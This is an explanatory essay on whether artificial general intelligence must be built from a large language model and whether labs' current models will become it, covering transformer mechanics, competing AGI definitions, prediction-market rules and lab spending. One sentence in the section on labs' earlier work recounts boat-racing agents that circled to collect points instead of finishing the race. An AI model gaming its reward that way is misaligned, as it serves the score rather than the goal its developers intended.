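# Must AGI be built from a large language model, and will the models of labs pursuing AGI become it?

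## Language models, AGI and five claims that are often confused

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive work, though authors set the bar differently. Large language models (LLMs) are the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Developers train them mainly to predict the next piece of a text, and then usually train them further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Several companies that sell the best-known LLMs also say they are trying to build AGI. OpenAI includes AGI in its mission statement, and Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, still describes AGI as the laboratory's guiding ambition.

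The claim that AGI must be an LLM is separate from the claim that today's chatbots will grow into AGI, and neither follows from what a company hopes to build. Some researchers expect LLMs to reach AGI, others expect a different design, and a third group thinks LLMs will help people invent that design. Much of the public argument between them goes wrong because people use one sentence about "LLMs and AGI" to mean several different things.

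### How an LLM works

Before a network can process text, software splits the text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words or punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. The network then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers it can do arithmetic on.

Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Multiplying these predictions together gives the probability of a whole text:

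P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

When a network is trained on the sentence "The vase fell off the shelf and broke," its error at the last word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to "broke". A probability of 0.6 gives an error of about 0.5, and a probability of 0.05 gives an error of about 3. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts every adjustable number in the network (the weights, or parameters) slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. To write text, the software picks a token using the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. A long answer takes thousands of these steps.

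Predicting "broke" requires information from "vase", which is several words back. Most LLMs handle this with the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its central operation is self-attention. At each position the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the results into weightings that add up to 1, and uses those weightings to average the values. The operation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are the stacked queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and an LLM blocks out later positions. So the position at "and" might put most of its weighting on "vase" and pick up the information that something fragile has fallen. Gradient descent, rather than a programmer, sets the weights that produce the queries and keys. A large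 model runs many of these operations side by side in each layer and stacks dozens of layers.

Pretraining is this prediction exercise at enormous scale. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. In a 2025 interview on the Big Technology Podcast, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, said LLMs are trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens of text, or roughly all of the public internet. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text very well but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet.

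Post-training fixes this and now does much more. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the newsletter Transformer described two stages of post-training. At first, developers mostly had people reward the answers they liked, and used reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by copying examples) to make such answers more likely. Increasingly, they also had the model practice on tasks with clear right answers, such as coding problems and mathematical proofs. A program checks each attempt, and the training process rewards those that pass. Transformer credited this automatic checking with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but noted that most of what the models know still comes from pretraining.

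The common remark that an LLM "just predicts the next token" still describes its output, because the model emits one token after another, but it is out of date as a description of the training. After the second kind of post-training, the weights depend on which attempts passed a test as well as on what people wrote. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, was trained in both ways. The company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend).

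When training ends, the developer freezes the weights, and this frozen set is called a checkpoint. Using a checkpoint doesn't change its weights, so a conversation leaves no trace in them. Anything the model seems to remember from an earlier conversation comes from text that the surrounding software, called the harness, has put back into its input. The harness can also give the model a browser or a place to run code, store its notes, and call it repeatedly until a task is finished. Companies improve the model and the harness separately. Alongside Astra, OpenAI updated its Codex harness, and together they finished tasks on a web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times as fast as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol set-up.

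Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness matters. The benchmark puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, and human testers solve essentially all of the environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test, which discards the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9% with a harness that let it keep that reasoning. The weights were the same both times. Any statement about what "the model" can do therefore needs to specify the harness.

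### Two definitions of AGI

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The wording goes back to April 2018, when The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on it. At the World Economic Forum, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and led it until August 2026, instead defined AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can", stressing the word "all" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He included the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists.

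Both definitions set a standard of performance without specifying an architecture, so neither determines whether AGI has to be an LLM.

A system could be hopeless at some things and still meet OpenAI's standard for AGI, provided that it beat people at most of the work that earns money. Under Hassabis's standard, a system would fail if it lacked a single ability. OpenAI's standard is harder to meet in other respects. It requires the system to outperform people, while Hassabis would accept a match, and it isn't limited to mental work, so read literally it includes plumbing and nursing.

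Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believes that the company has reached AGI but left users to judge whether GPT-6 Astra qualifies, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Under the Charter's definition, evidence about paid work could at least settle that question. The published evidence is mixed. Business Standard reported that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow. These percentages don't directly show whether Astra is better or worse than most workers. OpenAI's own benchmark for economically valuable work, GDPval, would be more relevant, but the company left it out of the launch materials, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*.

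By Hassabis's definition the answer is no, and office benchmarks hardly affect it. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in an April 2026 interview he named continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning among the unsolved problems. A checkpoint with frozen weights doesn't learn lastingly from experience as people do, whatever its test scores. If Astra beat people at most paid work, it would be AGI under the Charter but would still fall short of Hassabis's definition until someone solved the learning problem.

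So two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. The term has also become less precise, even at OpenAI. When asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took these remarks as a sign that AGI had become a marketing term.

### The five claims

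Under any given definition of AGI, someone who links it to LLMs might mean at least five different things.

- Necessity claim: developers can build AGI only from an LLM.
- Possibility claim: some feasible LLM would be AGI.
- Path claim: the first AGI will in fact be LLM-based.
- Scaling claim: more compute and data applied to current methods will suffice for AGI, without new ideas.
- Becoming claim: a particular current model, or its product line, will turn into AGI.

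"Feasible" in the possibility claim excludes machines that nobody could ever afford to train. "LLM-based" in the path claim is vague, because a system can contain an LLM alongside many other components. In the logic below, it means that the system as a whole still counts as an LLM.

| If this is true | then so is this | The reverse fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity claim, and AGI arrives | Path claim | an LLM gets there first, but another design could have done it too |
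| Path claim | Possibility claim | an LLM could be AGI, but another design gets there first |
| Scaling claim | Possibility claim | an LLM could be AGI, but only with a new idea, such as a way to keep learning after release |

The top row needs the condition "and AGI arrives" because the necessity claim does not imply that AGI will arrive. Someone can consistently believe that only an LLM could be AGI and that no LLM could be, but they must then conclude that there will never be AGI.

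Neither the path claim nor the scaling claim implies the other. Scaling might be enough to reach AGI in 2040, but some other design might reach it in 2035, in which case the scaling claim is true and the path claim false. Or the first AGI might be an LLM that includes a major new idea, in which case the path claim is true and the scaling claim false.

The becoming claim differs from the other four because it is about a product, and a product can keep its name when its design changes. Google could one day sell a system called Gemini that isn't an LLM. If that system were AGI, the Gemini line would have become AGI while the other four claims were false. If the product is still an LLM when it becomes AGI, the becoming claim entails the possibility claim. Conversely, the first AGI could be an LLM that a new company trains from scratch, which would make the path claim true without any of today's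 products becoming AGI.

The entailments also limit forecasts. Someone who gives the possibility claim a probability of 40% cannot consistently give the path claim 60%, because if the first AGI is an LLM, then an LLM can be AGI. The scaling claim also cannot be more probable than the possibility claim, but it can be much less probable. A forecaster can consistently give the possibility claim 90% and the scaling claim 10%.

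### Reading a quotation with the claims in hand

LeCun is probably the best-known critic of LLMs as a route to human-level AI. In the 2025 podcast, he said the field is "not going to get to human-level AI by just scaling up LLMs". Language Log, a linguistics blog, transcribed the sentence in *AMI not AGI?*. Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash* that LeCun made the same statement to the news agency AFP.

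If "human-level AI" means AGI here, the word "just" limits LeCun's denial to the scaling claim. A reader could accept his whole sentence and still believe the other four claims: that an LLM with one more invention would be AGI, that such a system will come first, that no other design could ever work, and that the system will be a descendant of Claude.

LeCun rejects more than that in other statements. Earlier in the same Big Technology Podcast interview, he said that whatever AI can one day come up with truly original questions "will not be LLMs", although it might use one as a component for putting thoughts into words. At Davos in January 2026 he went further, saying in Kahn's report, "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs". This denies the possibility claim and therefore, according to the table, the path and scaling claims too. He also expects a different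 kind of system, one that learns from video and other data about the physical world, to succeed eventually, so he must reject the necessity claim as well. An LLM that reached AGI thanks to one major new idea would refute his Davos statement but not the 2025 sentence.

Journalists blur this distinction fairly often. Kahn's article opens by presenting both LeCun and Hassabis as saying that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence. But it then quotes Hassabis as saying "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs", which expresses doubt that scaling alone will be enough. In a later podcast quoted by Transformer, Hassabis said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. So he gives the scaling claim about even odds at most, and perhaps less, depending on how much "some innovation"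 covers. We can't infer his odds on the possibility claim from this, because the missing ideas could add to an LLM or replace it.

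## What counts as an LLM-based system

Whether Hassabis's missing ideas would add to an LLM or replace it depends on how much an engineer can change before the result stops being an LLM, and there is no agreed answer. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, complained that researchers, journalists and legislators all used the term without a working definition, and asked whether only transformers qualify and where models that handle images fit. The question has since become harder because developers have begun to change nearly every part of the standard method for building LLMs.

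### Four criteria that come apart

People may call a system an LLM because of its network design (a transformer), its training objective (predicting the next token), its training data (mostly text that people wrote) or its role in a larger system (the part that does the reasoning). The original ChatGPT more or less met all four criteria, so people didn't have to choose between them.

A system can meet some of these criteria and fail others. A transformer trained to predict the next move in millions of chess games has the design and objective of an LLM, but it wasn't trained on text. An n-gram model, which predicts the next word by counting how often short sequences of words occur, has the right objective and data but no neural network. A voice assistant added to a chess engine can be an LLM and have no part in choosing the moves. Reinforcement learning also makes a model less dependent on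 human text.

Rogers and Luccioni proposed three requirements for an LLM. It models text and can generate it, its developers pretrained it on a large corpus (at least a billion tokens, for English), and people can adapt it to other tasks. The definition doesn't require a transformer, so n-gram models qualify if the corpus is big enough. BERT, a 2018 Google model that learned to fill in hidden words, also qualifies. A model that also handles images qualifies as long as it outputs text. The definition works well enough for deciding which papers are about LLMs, but it is less useful for forecasting because it covers a single model and leaves open what to call a system in which an LLM is one of many parts.

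### Three attempts at an exact rule

On Manifold, a prediction-market website, people bet mostly play money on questions that other users write. Whoever writes a question has to specify how to settle it, so some questions define their terms unusually carefully.

The most exact definition is in Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* It defines a transformer as a network whose "primary mechanism for integrating information across sequence positions is self-attention". If a design combines attention with something else, attention must account for more than half of the mixing of information between tokens, measured by the number of parameters in the relevant layers. Linear attention, a variant that needs less computation, counts as attention. Recurrence, in which the network carries a summary forward from token to token instead of looking back at each earlier one, does not. State-space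 models such as Mamba work in a similar way and are also excluded. If public information leaves the answer unclear, the developers' description decides. If an AGI is made of several models, the market's creator looks at whichever one does most of the reasoning and planning. The rule therefore considers a model's design and its role in the system, but not its training objective or data.

Isaac King wrote a much looser rule for the Manifold market *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* It resolves Yes if some architecture would "unambiguously count as both an LLM and AGI" and the world's combined computing power at the market's creation could train and run it. If people disagree about what an LLM or an AGI is, Manifold's users vote. King also excluded systems that would take a thousand years to answer a question. He edited the description after a user proposed a frozen transformer that would run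 in a loop and work through every possible program, including any that was an AGI.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, published his questionnaire *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024) because he thought that people with confident opinions about AI mostly made claims too vague to refute. One of his questions, reproduced on Manifold as *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs we currently use*, asks whether the best AI system in 2027, and in 2030, will be recognizable as a slight modification of the LLMs of 2024. To count, the system must be "recognizable as an improved Llama" in the same way that someone from 2017 would recognize the core idea of Llama 3, Meta's open model, as the transformer of that year, despite seven years of improvements. Diffusion and state-space models count as new architectures.

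These rules bear on different claims. The transformer market is about which AGI comes first, so it tests a version of the path claim, while King's market tests the possibility claim. Carlini's question doesn't mention AGI, and the best system of 2030 could easily be an improved Llama that is far from AGI. We can still use all of the rules to sort designs, by asking whether an AGI built in a given way would pass the part of each rule that concerns LLMs.

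### Qwen3.5 and other hybrids

Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026. According to Qwen's model card, the 397-billion-parameter version has 60 layers in 15 blocks of four. Each block has three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full self-attention layer.

Full attention keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, so its total cost grows with the square of the length of the text. Gated DeltaNet keeps a matrix S of fixed size instead. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), in which the Qwen team describes a newer model with the same three-to-one ratio, gives the update at each token t:

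Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ, with output yₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, and I is the identity matrix. The number α, between 0 and 1, scales down the old contents. The terms with β partly erase what the matrix stored under the current key and write the new value in its place. The team keeps some full-attention layers because a fixed-size memory can't exactly reproduce how full attention retrieves individual earlier tokens.

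This is both linear attention, which passes the transformer rule, and recurrence, which fails it. If α and the writing strength are set to 1 and the erasing step is left out, S is the running total of kᵢvᵢᵀ over all tokens so far. The output is then the sum of (qₜ·kᵢ)vᵢ, which is attention without the softmax. A program can compute this sum by looking back at every token or by updating a matrix, with the same result. The same calculation therefore passes or fails the rule depending on how it is described.

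The literature does not help in choosing between them. Alibaba Cloud's release post, *Qwen3.5*, calls the layers linear attention. *TokenGate* (2026), a paper on shortening inputs, calls them a linear recurrence with no attention weights. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), which introduced the design, presents it as an improvement on Mamba2, and the transformer rule excludes Mamba by name.

If Gated DeltaNet is attention, all of Qwen3.5's mixing is attention and the model passes. If it is recurrence, the model fails, because only the full-attention layers count, and they hold about 23% of the mixing parameters by a rough calculation from the head sizes on the model card. Qwen's description of the model as a "causal language model" with a "hybrid architecture" doesn't settle the question. If only full attention counts and we measure arithmetic instead of parameters, Qwen3.5 would fail on a short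 document but pass on a long one, because full attention takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer. On the same rough figures, it does over half of the mixing arithmetic once a token has about 16,000 others before it.

The rule could also classify nearly identical models differently. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares hybrids of 31.6 billion parameters that had the same attention layers and training recipe and differed only in their recurrent part. One used Mamba-2, which the rule counts as a state-space model. Another used KDA (Kimi Delta Attention), which could fairly be called linear attention.

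Qwen3.5 clearly counts as an LLM under King's rule, since hardly anyone would deny that it is one. It probably passes Carlini's test as well. *Gated Delta Networks* replaced self-attention but kept Llama's overall layout, and Qwen3.5 puts some of the attention back. One could still object that most of Qwen3.5's mixing layers are closer to the state-space models that Carlini excludes.

Hybrids are also serious competitors to full-attention transformers. The Qwen team trained a 25-billion-parameter model of each kind on the same amount of data, and the hybrid scored higher on eight of nine benchmarks. Its average was 53.8%, against 49.9% for the transformer. These are the developer's own tests at a modest scale. But if the advantage holds in larger models, the first AGI could well be a hybrid, and bets on whether it is a transformer would depend on how people classify a matrix update.

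### Text diffusion

Text diffusion models keep the transformer and the human text but change the training objective. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes iLLaDA, a model whose training process draws a number t between 0 and 1 for each text, hides each token with probability t, and trains the network to recover all the hidden tokens at once. From "The vase ▢ off the ▢ and broke," it has to recover "fell" and "shelf", using words on both sides of each gap. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) gives the loss for the earlier LLaDA model:

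loss = −(1/t) × the sum of log P(hidden token | visible text) over the hidden tokens

Dividing by t corrects for the larger number of tokens hidden when t is higher. The trained model can fill in many tokens per pass instead of one.

*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled diffusion language models up to 100 billion parameters, and *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) covers open models from Google and Nvidia. Nvidia's models are trained jointly on next-token prediction and diffusion, so even the difference in training objective is one of degree.

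An AGI of this kind would count as LLM-based under the transformer rule, which ignores the training objective. It would not count under Carlini's test, although his wording fits poorly, since he lists diffusion among "models that are not transformers" and iLLaDA is a transformer. King's rule would probably require a vote. Rogers and Luccioni would count it, because they treat next-token prediction as a special case of predicting hidden tokens.

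### Robots and proof search

Suppose a company takes an LLM that can process images and trains it on recorded robot movements until it outputs motor commands. The design hasn't changed, so the transformer rule still gives a Yes. If a separate controller moves the limbs, the answer depends on the model that does the planning. Under Rogers and Luccioni's definition, the model remains an LLM only as long as it can still output text. A trader on King's market asked whether models such as GPT-4o, which also handles images and sound, count as LLMs. Carlini's comparison with Llama supports a Yes if the company only added inputs and outputs, but the comparison gets weaker as robot data replaces text.

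AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, raises the question of what role a language model must play for a system to count as LLM-based. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its core as a transformer of 3 billion parameters, pretrained by next-token prediction on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. DeepMind then trained it on about 300,000 steps from human proofs, followed by reinforcement learning on its own attempts at some 80 million formal problems. At each point in a proof, the network generates possible next steps and estimates how hard the rest will be. A tree search explores the promising steps, and the proof checker Lean verifies every step. A separate LLM based on Gemini translated ordinary problems into Lean's formal language for training. At the 2024 International Mathematical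 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems.

The search clearly contributes to the system's reasoning, since increasing it from 2 minutes to 12 hours of chip time per problem raised the success rate by more than 10 percentage points on two benchmarks. But reinforcement learning seems to have moved much of the skill into the network, because the fully trained system solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations, which earlier versions couldn't match with vastly more. The network is also less a product of human text because it learned that skill from its own proofs.

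An AGI built this way would probably count under the transformer rule, because the rule compares models and the tree search isn't a model. King's "unambiguously" is a much stricter standard, which such an AGI would probably not meet. One trader on his market compared an LLM inside an agent to the motor of a car. Carlini's test depends on which component controls the system. His questionnaire explicitly counts an LLM that runs programs as an AI system, so a general LLM that calls Lean when it needs to would easily pass. A search algorithm that calls a small specialized network looks much less like an improved Llama.

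| An AGI built like this | Manifold's transformer rule | King's rule | Carlini's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Yes if Gated DeltaNet is attention, no if it is recurrence | Yes | Probably yes |
| Text diffusion model on a transformer | Yes | Goes to a vote | No |
| Multimodal model in a robot | Yes if a transformer does the planning | Goes to a vote | Yes if the core is still an LLM |
| AlphaProof | Probably yes | Probably no | Probably no |

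No row gets a clear Yes from all three, though none of these designs is exotic.

### What to fix before forecasting

A skeptic could conclude that the path claim is empty, because almost nothing could refute it under a loose definition of "LLM-based" and it is almost certainly false under a strict one.

If a system is LLM-based whenever it contains an LLM, nearly any AGI that talks to people will qualify. LeCun's preferred kind of system would too, since he allows that an LLM might put its output into words, so the definition would count him as wrong even if AGI were built the way he prefers. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* also defines "transformer-like" broadly, requiring self-attention at the core but allowing recurrent layers, parallel decoding, search and external tools. King's market has a related problem. It can resolve No only if there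 is a consensus that no feasible LLM could ever be AGI, and one trader complained that it "effectively cannot resolve to no".

At the other extreme, "LLM" could mean a pure transformer that learned only by predicting the next token of human text. GPT-6 Astra already fails this definition, because OpenAI also used reinforcement learning. If an AGI failed it too, we would learn nothing about whether the critics of LLMs had been right.

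A good definition has to include the systems that everyone now calls LLMs and exclude at least one design that serious researchers are pursuing. One option is to count a system as LLM-based if the component that does most of its reasoning was pretrained mainly by predicting human text. Qwen3.5 counts under this definition, whatever people call its layers, and so do text diffusion models. A system that learned to reason from video and used an LLM only to talk would not count. If such a system became AGI, it would refute the claim that AGI must be built from an LLM.

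The phrase "does most of its reasoning" is the weak point, but a forecaster can make it more testable by specifying an experiment that replaces the LLM with a much weaker one that can still translate between words and the system's internal format. If the system still solves hard problems, the LLM wasn't doing most of the reasoning. Outsiders may be unable to run this experiment, and a trader on King's market expects the first laboratory with AGI to keep its architecture secret. The forecast therefore needs a named judge, a date and a default verdict. The default can easily decide a bet. For example, Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* resolves Yes if its creator finds the result too close to call.

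Deciding in advance whether specific, named hard cases count also helps, as does giving a probability under more than one definition. Someone might give a 70% probability that the first AGI will be LLM-based in the middle sense above, and 40% that it will be both LLM-based in that sense and recognizable as an improved Llama. The 30-point gap is the probability that the first AGI will still get its reasoning from a text-trained model but have a design that Carlini would call new.

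## What a company's AGI goal says about its current products

A forecaster who has settled on a definition of "LLM-based" still needs evidence about which kind of AGI is coming. Many people start with what the companies say they are building, and reason roughly like this:

1. The lab aims to build AGI.
2. The lab sells LLMs.
3. A lab sells early versions of whatever it aims to build.
4. So the lab's LLMs will become AGI.

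The first two statements are true of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The argument depends almost entirely on the third, which is false as a general rule. SpaceX, for example, wants to settle Mars. Its rockets may well be early versions of the ships that would go there, but it also sells satellite internet, which mainly brings in money. Someone who knew only the company's goal couldn't tell which product was an early version of those ships and which was mainly a source of money.

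The conclusion wouldn't follow even if the third statement were true. Engineers often throw early versions away, and a lab can aim at AGI for decades and never build it.

### Goals older than the products

DeepMind and OpenAI were both trying to build AGI before LLMs existed in their present form. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), quotes a message from around the company's founding in 2015, in which Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote that "the mission would be to create the first general AI". Google's researchers introduced the transformer two years later.

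DeepMind and OpenAI both worked on other kinds of AI before chatbots. DeepMind's best-known early research drew on neuroscience and mostly used agents trained by reinforcement learning, according to Transformer. In 2017, its AlphaZero program learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. OpenAI worked on robotics and trained agents to steer boats in a racing game, where the agents learned to drive in circles because this earned more points than finishing the race.

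In 2017, the third premise would have implied that AGI would descend from a board-game program. Both labs then switched to LLMs and kept the goal. Their early work remained useful as one component of LLM development, since reinforcement learning is now a large part of post-training, but nobody could have predicted that role from a mission statement.

A lab may sell its models because it needs money, whether or not it has found the right route to AGI. OpenAI gave money as the reason for its first big commercial deal. In a July 2019 post, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), the company said it needed a lot of capital for computing power. It wrote that "the most obvious way to cover costs is to build a product", but that this would change its focus, so it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft instead. The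 post also described those technologies as a sequence of increasingly powerful systems. OpenAI probably saw its models as steps toward AGI as well as a source of money, but the need for money would have been a sufficient reason to sell them.

Products can help a lab in other ways too. When a model fails for a customer, the developer can use the failure as training data. Labs also use their own models to write software for their research. An LLM could contribute a great deal to AGI in these ways even if the AGI had a completely different design.

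### What the companies have said

What a company aims to build, what its current products can do, and how AGI could be reached are separate questions.

OpenAI's Charter states a goal, as do DeepMind's description of AGI as its guiding ambition and Mark Zuckerberg's wish for Meta to build "superintelligence". In an announcement about its corporate structure, OpenAI also referred to "other AGI labs like Anthropic and X.ai". The label "AGI lab" describes what these companies are trying to build, and applying it to Anthropic doesn't imply that Claude is AGI.

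Altman's statements have shifted from how to reach AGI to what current products can do. In November 2023 the Financial Times asked him whether Microsoft would keep investing in OpenAI. VentureBeat reported that he hoped so, because AGI was still far off and would require far more compute. This is a loose claim about the route to AGI, and it mentions no need for new ideas. OpenAI had similarly predicted in a February 2023 post that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". By January 2026, according to Kahn, Altman had said that we were already beginning to slip past human-level AGI toward superintelligence. That is a claim about existing systems, as is Greg Brockman's remark about GPT-6 Astra.

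Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast at Davos that month that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year, do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two, and eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five. He didn't specify a design, but the first deadline, January 2027, more or less implies one. A year is very little time to invent, train and release a new kind of system, so Amodei must have been thinking mainly of LLMs similar to the ones his company already sold.

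Hassabis was running the development of Gemini, one of the world's leading LLMs, when he said at the same conference that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. He gave a 50% chance of reaching AGI within the decade, though not with models built exactly like today's. The gaps he listed included learning from just a few examples and better planning. He was pursuing AGI and selling an LLM while expecting that something important about the design would have to change, so a company's goal doesn't necessarily reveal what its leaders think of its products.

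People at Meta disagreed about how to reach the company's goal. Zuckerberg wanted superintelligence, and Meta put tens of billions of dollars into data centers. LeCun, its chief AI scientist, believed that LLMs couldn't deliver even human-level AI. He left in November 2025 to found his own company, AMI Labs. He said at Davos that Meta's decision to focus exclusively on LLMs had contributed to his departure, and that his views had made him unpopular at Meta.

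"Exclusively" is probably too strong, since Transformer reports that in 2025 Meta also hired Tim Brooks, who had led DeepMind's work on simulating the world, to build models that generate several kinds of media. But LeCun objects to most generative models too, so the hire is unlikely to have satisfied him. An outsider who knew only that Meta wanted superintelligence couldn't have guessed which method it would fund. We can reasonably infer Meta's choice from LeCun's departure, but not much about whether the method it chose works.

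### How much the goal is worth as evidence

We can put a rough number on how far a lab's stated goal should move someone who is undecided. Take a lab that will one day build AGI, and suppose there is a 0.50 chance that its AGI will be LLM-based. Suppose also that the lab would announce AGI as its goal with probability 0.95 if its AGI is going to be LLM-based, and with probability 0.90 if it isn't. After the lab makes the announcement, Bayes' rule gives:

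P(LLM-based | announcement) = (0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.90) = 0.475 / 0.925 ≈ 0.51

The announcement changes the estimate by about one percentage point. These inputs are invented, but there is good reason to make the 0.90 high because labs with other designs announce the same goal. DeepMind did so while it was training agents to play games. David Silver, who led that research, has since left to found Ineffable Intelligence. He still aims to build superintelligence, and he plans to do it without imitating human data at all.

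The result depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.95 to 0.90, or about 1.06. Moving someone from 0.50 to 0.90 would take roughly 40 independent pieces of evidence this weak, and similar mission statements from 40 companies would not be independent. With the same inputs, a lab that declined to announce the goal would lower the estimate to about 0.33. That is a much bigger change, but almost every lab announces the goal, so this evidence is rarely available.

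### Why spending and hiring say more

A lab can announce a goal of building AGI without committing to any method. Its spending does commit it to particular methods, at least for a while, because a chip that spends a month training an LLM can't be used for anything else that month. The way a lab divides its compute therefore depends partly on what its leaders expect to work. A technical roadmap is also more informative than a mission because it names a method, and outsiders can check later whether the lab delivered. At the start of 2025, for example, DeepMind announced plans for "massive generative models that simulate the world". We can infer from these plans that the lab was funding more than chatbots, which we couldn't infer from its ambition to build AGI.

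The best defense of the original inference is that the labs put most of their compute into LLMs, which they would hardly do if they expected something else to become AGI. LeCun complained about this concentration at Davos, saying, "In Silicon Valley, everybody is working on the same thing."

It would be a mistake to wave this away.

Suppose a lab would spend this way with probability 0.95 if its AGI will be LLM-based and 0.50 if it won't. The spending then raises the estimate that its AGI will be LLM-based from 0.50 to about 0.66, a far bigger increase than the mission statement justified. The second probability can't be much lower than 0.50, because LLMs earn money whether or not they lead to AGI, and because a lab can be wrong about its own future. Headline spending figures also overstate the commitment to LLMs. In October 2025, OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's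 cloud services, but that computing can serve customers as well as train models, and could later train other kinds of neural network.

Spending affects the outcome as well as revealing what a lab believes. If LLMs get a hundred times the compute of any rival design, they are more likely to reach AGI first, even if a rival would have won on equal funding. Transformer makes the related point that LLMs may get there before any of the alternatives are ready. This argument supports the path claim but not the necessity claim, and it would be just as strong if the labs had never mentioned AGI.

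Hiring can also be informative, but it is easy to read too much into it. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Google had brought him back less than two years earlier through a $2.7 billion deal with his start-up, Character.AI. Shazeer leads research on AI architecture at OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*.

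OpenAI's hiring of Noam Shazeer suggests that the lab isn't relying on more compute alone, which counts slightly against the scaling claim, but it is very weak evidence about the path claim. Transformer's article took the hire as a hint that the transformer may not last, since even one of its inventors was looking beyond it. But Shopifreaks' *OpenAI hires Google DeepMind researcher Noam Shazeer away from Google* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, says he will work both on new architectures and on evolving the transformer. A lab that was sure of LLMs would still want him, if only to make them cheaper to run. And a new architecture trained mainly on human text would still be an LLM in the sense that matters for most forecasts.

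Researchers who lose faith in LLMs tend to leave their companies, as LeCun and Silver did. Jerry Tworek also left OpenAI. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that while there he expected large-scale reinforcement learning might bring AGI in 2025, and that he now wants an architecture that keeps learning after release. The people who stay will therefore agree with each other more than the field as a whole does, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

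All of these people have a financial interest in what they say. Altman made his remark about needing much more compute when a journalist asked whether his biggest investor would keep paying. A company raising money for data centers benefits if investors think that AGI is reachable and that the obstacle is a lack of compute. LeCun benefits if they think LLMs won't lead to AGI, because AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build something else. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, joked that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding. Hassabis's caution is more persuasive than either man's position because he was playing down a product that his own company sells, although it also suited a lab that was funding other designs.

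### Missing breakthroughs don't imply a long wait

A lab leader's belief that breakthroughs are missing also doesn't necessarily mean that the lab is far from AGI. Hassabis said that one or two more breakthroughs might be needed, and in the same week estimated that AGI was five to ten years away.

These two statements are compatible because we can't infer from the number of missing ideas how long it will take to find them. Suppose AGI requires two new ideas, and researchers have a 25% chance each year of finding each one, independently of the other. The chance of finding a given idea within five years is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%, and the chance of finding both is about 58%. But nobody knows the true yearly chance, and if it were 5%, the chance of finding both within five years would be only about 5%. Turning the ideas into a working system would take additional time.

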